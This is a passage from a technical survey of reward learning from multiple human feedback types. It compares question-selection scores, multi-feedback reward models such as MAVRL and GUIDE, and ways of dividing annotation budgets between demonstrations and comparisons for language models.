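If β is 5, comparing A with B provides no information, because every network predicts that the person will pick A 99 per cent of the time. Comparing A with C provides 0.80 bits, because two networks favour A and two favour C. The yes/no question "Is A acceptable?" also provides 0.80 bits if the person accepts anything with a reward above 2.5. A system that asked about the trajectories with the widest spread of scores would compare A with B, the least informative of the three queries.

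The score of the yes/no question can also be misleading. If the scores for C rose from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1, the networks would differ only by a constant. No comparison could then distinguish them, but the yes/no question would still score 0.80 bits for information about a constant that doesn't affect which trajectory is best. Networks trained only on comparisons of equally long trajectories can easily differ in this way. A designer can remove the constants by subtracting each network's average score from its scores before scoring the questions.

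The log₂ M limit on scores is only 2 bits with four networks, and raising it takes more networks and therefore more computing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which collects comparisons for training language models, reduces the computing by putting several small networks on top of a large language model with fixed weights. Each response goes through the large model once, and new answers update only the small networks.

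Updating the networks' probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer takes almost no computation, but with so few networks, a handful of answers can leave nearly all the probability on one of them. Retraining the networks avoids this but takes longer.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, simplify the problem by working only with the network's last layer. That layer has the w · Φ form again, with learned features. They score comparisons by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer would determine the weights. With one feature and β = 1, it is

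p · (1 − p) · (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. An identical pair scores zero, so this method avoids the absurd question that volume removal prefers. The same measure exists for any choice set: it is the variance of the options' features, with each option weighted by the probability that the person chooses it. A designer could therefore use it to score demonstrations and corrections too, but Shen and colleagues use it only to choose comparisons.

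### Six feedback types, one network each

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a neural reward model on each of six types of simulated feedback.

| Feedback type | Simulated answer | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour | Predict the score |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Rank the better one higher |
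| Demonstration | An expert's behaviour | Rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's behaviour from the same starting state as a given attempt | Rank it above the attempt |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar states and actions | Predict that reward |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups | Rank the better group higher |

The experiments used ten simulated tasks, of which six involved locomotion, one a robot arm and three a car. Each feedback type supplied 10,000 answers per task, about either stretches of up to 50 steps or groups of states. An agent then learned the task from each reward model alone.

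In three tasks, some feedback types led to behaviour as good as the expert's. In others, such as a swimming task and a four-legged walking task, all types did significantly worse than training on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally did best, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. The simulation favours descriptions because each one gives the network the average true reward of a region, which is nearly what it has to learn. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

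The ranking also depended on the number of answers. With fewer answers, comparisons remained relatively useful, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less so. This matters for interactive learning, where a person might answer 20 questions rather than 10,000. Metz and colleagues caution that they computed the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset, so the smaller samples may not represent ratings and descriptions fairly.

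The accuracy of the learned reward was a poor predictor of the agent's behaviour. In a task with a simulated humanoid, reward models that matched the true reward poorly still led to near-expert behaviour, especially when they were learned from demonstrations. This is another reason to score questions by their effect on behaviour.

Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by putting the six networks' outputs on a common scale and averaging them. A second version gave more weight to networks with lower uncertainty, estimated from the spread of four overlapping sub-networks. The combination matched the best single type in a running task but did no better than the average single type in a two-legged walking task. In earlier trials with five types, every pair that left out corrections did better than either of its members alone, so adding a weak type can cancel the benefit of combining.

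The weighting formula may be part of the problem, because dividing by the uncertainty can give less certain networks too much influence. Suppose one network predicts a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another predicts −1 with an uncertainty of 2. The formula gives 0.6. If the predictions are independent evidence about the same number, Bayes' rule divides by the square of the uncertainty instead and gives 0.88.

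### One network for several types

MAVRL, from Baur and colleagues, trains one reward network on every type of answer. For each state and action, the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about the reward. A separate answer model for each type then links the reward to the answers:

- **Comparisons** follow the exponential choice model.
- **Demonstrations** follow the same model one step at a time, so that actions with better long-run consequences are more likely.
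- **Ratings** depend on which of several thresholds the trajectory's reward passes.
- **Stops** become more likely as the robot's losses mount up.

Training adjusts the network to maximise

Σ fit(m) − λ₁ · (distance from the starting belief) + λ₂ · (consistency with long-run values)

The sum is over the feedback types, and fit(m) is the expected log-probability of the answers of type m. The two λs apply to the whole network, so the designer doesn't have to set a weight for each type.

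However, the designer still influences how much each type counts through its reliability parameter. The printed formula also averages the fit over the answers of each type, so one demonstration would count as much as 64 comparisons together. Bayes' rule would instead add up the evidence from every answer. The program may correct for this, since its tuning options include an "importance weighting" switch.

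In a grid world, each feedback type left a different pattern of uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain across large areas. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overestimated the reward in places that the trajectories often passed through. Ratings located the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops identified bad areas without showing where to go.

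Baur and colleagues first fixed the number of answers for each feedback type and let the combined learner use them all. In the grids, the combined learner had 385 answers (64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration), while the comparison-only learner had 64. They then repeated the test with the same total for every learner, 64 answers in the grids and 256 in the lunar lander task. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

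| Task | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal totals | Best pair, equal totals | All four types, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

When every learner received the same total number of answers, combining all four feedback types was worse than using the best single type in two grids and no better in the third. Much of the combined learner's lead in the first test therefore came from having more answers. In the grids, only well-chosen pairs of types kept their gains with equal totals, although Baur and colleagues conclude more generally that the gains persist. Demonstrations with ratings did best in the first two grids by wide margins,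 but many of the scores there had standard errors of around 10 points. In two simpler control tasks, every learner scored above 97 with equal totals, so those tasks don't show which method is better.

The division of the budget probably explains the poor results for all four types. A search tried between 125 and 200 ways of dividing the answers and training the network, and scored each with the true reward. Giving nearly all the answers to demonstrations and ratings could have scored close to 99 in the cliff grid, but the search evidently didn't find such a split. A system working with a real person couldn't run this search, because it doesn't have the true reward. The test also counted a demonstration and a stop as one answer each, regardless of the effort they take.

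MAVRL did better than averaging separately trained models, the approach Metz and colleagues took. It scored 100.0 against 54.9 in the cliff grid, 95.3 against 47.3 in the trap grid, and 93.5 against 59.9 in the lunar lander task. Training MAVRL took about 5 seconds in the grids, where a standard sampling method took about 155 seconds, and training it for the lunar lander took 47 seconds. If a robot retrained from scratch after every answer, a 47-second wait would be about as long as the waits people complained about in the Fetch arm study.

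### Using a learned belief to choose the next question

Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues only combine answers they already have. Both leave the choice of the next question to future work.

In principle, a system could sample rewards from MAVRL's belief, compute the probability of each answer under each sample, and use these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain. This is simple for comparisons and ratings, where the probabilities depend only on the trajectories' total rewards. It fails for demonstrations and stops, because MAVRL learns a single estimate of each action's long-run value. A demonstration would have the same probability under every sampled reward, so the calculated gain would be zero. The system would need separate long-run values for each sample, and computing them is the slow step that MAVRL avoids.

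MAVRL's samples also treat the errors at different steps as independent. If the uncertainty at each of 32 steps is 1, the uncertainty about the total is 5.7 when the errors are independent, but 32 when they are perfectly correlated. Someone who minds the cup passing over the laptop minds it at every step, so the real errors tend to be correlated. The system would therefore underestimate how much it could learn from a question about a whole trajectory.

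*VISTA* (2026), which adapts a language model to a user's values after a few survey answers, avoids this problem through the form of its belief. Its network outputs a belief about one list of numbers that describes the user, and each sample of that list predicts the answers to every question. The system draws 64 samples and picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the answers it will later need to predict. After each answer, it updates the belief by running the network once, without retraining. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

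VISTA chooses only among survey questions, but its method could compare any feedback types whose answers a model can predict. VISTA learns to predict answers from earlier respondents' data, so it needs data from other people before it can question a new user.

### GUIDE: a language model system that chooses the type

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends investment portfolios through conversation and chooses the type of each question as it goes. A language model writes the questions and interprets free-text answers, but the system represents its beliefs about the person's preferences in the older way, as 200 weighted samples of how much they care about dimensions such as risk.

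GUIDE begins with open discussion to find out which dimensions matter to the person. When more discussion is expected to reveal little, it moves on to three types of question: comparisons of two portfolios, questions about firm rules such as a maximum level of risk, and questions about which of two dimensions matters more. It scores each by the expected fall in uncertainty about the person's ranking of the portfolios. This score ignores differences in weights that don't change the ranking, but it still counts learning the order of the worst portfolios.

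The system then multiplies each feedback type's score by a number that reflects its record. This multiplier starts at 1, moves halfway towards 0 whenever an answer of that type fails to reduce the uncertainty, and moves halfway towards 1 whenever one succeeds. Two initial failures therefore cut a type's score to a quarter of its unadjusted value. Callaghan's learner had no such adjustment when its progress stalled.

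Another adjustment penalises answers that would leave few samples with any real weight. GUIDE multiplies the gain from each answer by the square of the share of samples that would remain. Suppose all the samples have equal weight and imply different rankings, and the person never makes mistakes:

| Question | Gain | Samples remaining | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely answers | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.25 bits |
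| Four equally likely answers | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.125 bits |

The adjustment reverses the ranking, so under these conditions questions worth about 0.7 bits rank above more informative ones. It protects a small set of samples, but reusing it for a robot would put demonstrations at a serious disadvantage.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five investors simulated by a language model, with 75 portfolios and 50 runs for each investor. The table shows how much less the recommended portfolio was worth to the investor than the best one, so lower is better. Both versions had the same opening phase and the same starting information about typical investors.

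| Turn | Comparisons only | All question types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Choosing among feedback types helped slightly for the first five turns but then made results worse, and by turn 15 the loss was three times that of the version limited to comparisons. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a rarely used type can look informative late in the session but disturb a belief that already fits well. The opening phase mattered far more than the mix of questions, since a version with only comparisons and no opening phase still had a loss of 0.237 at turn 5. GUIDE's stopping rule might have ended many sessions before the decline, but every session in the test ran for 15 turns.

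GUIDE also does not account for effort, which may differ greatly between open questions and comparisons. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) measured the workload of personalising an assistive robot for people with paralysis. Participants found describing what they wanted, in speech or text, much less demanding than answering comparisons. But the comparison method covered every pair of settings, which required up to 153 answers. A system that selected which comparisons to ask would need far fewer.

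### Dividing an annotation budget for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice on a larger scale, between paying for written answers (demonstrations) and paying for judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 training runs to find the best split between the two. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples and tested summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The models trained on the written answers first and then on the comparisons.

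With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the number of examples. A good split could save a lot of data. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25 per cent written answers did as well as 20,000 with 75 per cent written answers.

Using no written answers worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and training on comparisons didn't teach it to set out its reasoning in the required form. Spending less than 10 per cent of the budget on written answers before moving to comparisons improved scores on analytical tests such as school mathematics by 15 to 20 per cent. The written answers change the model's behaviour so that the comparisons are more useful, whereas the first demonstration in DemPref narrows a belief about the reward.

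Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the cost of a written answer from ten times that of a comparison to one fifth of it. At most prices, it was best to start with some written answers and then spend more on comparisons. Spending more on written answers was better only when the budget was small or written answers were much cheaper than comparisons.

Actual prices are uncertain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives the cost of a large project in which people judged pairs of answers, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to repeat such a project.

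| Item | Cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer by a person | $0.50 to $1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Comparison by a person | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Comparison by a person | $0.10 to $0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison by a person | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Written answer by a language model | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
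| Comparison by a language model | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison by a language model, including writing the conversation | $0.010 to $0.019 | Banerjee and colleagues |

The cost estimates for a human comparison differ by a factor of 13. Depending on which figures a developer uses, a human-written answer costs from less than half to ten times as much as a comparison. Each comparison in the Skywork project took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.

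Banerjee and colleagues divided a budget between human and machine comparisons. Machine comparisons gave most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars, while human comparisons became competitive only at about $13,000, and only on some tasks. Mixing the two sources didn't combine their strengths. With one model on the summarising task, every mixture won 52 to 56 per cent of head-to-head judgements against reference summaries, compared with 59 per cent for human comparisons alone and 72 per cent for machine comparisons alone.

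None of these three projects includes edits or ratings, and none chooses the next type of feedback based on the feedback so far. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed each split before training. Their results suggest a simple adaptive version, which they did not test. A developer would buy written answers in small batches until the model reliably answers in the right form, then switch to comparisons.
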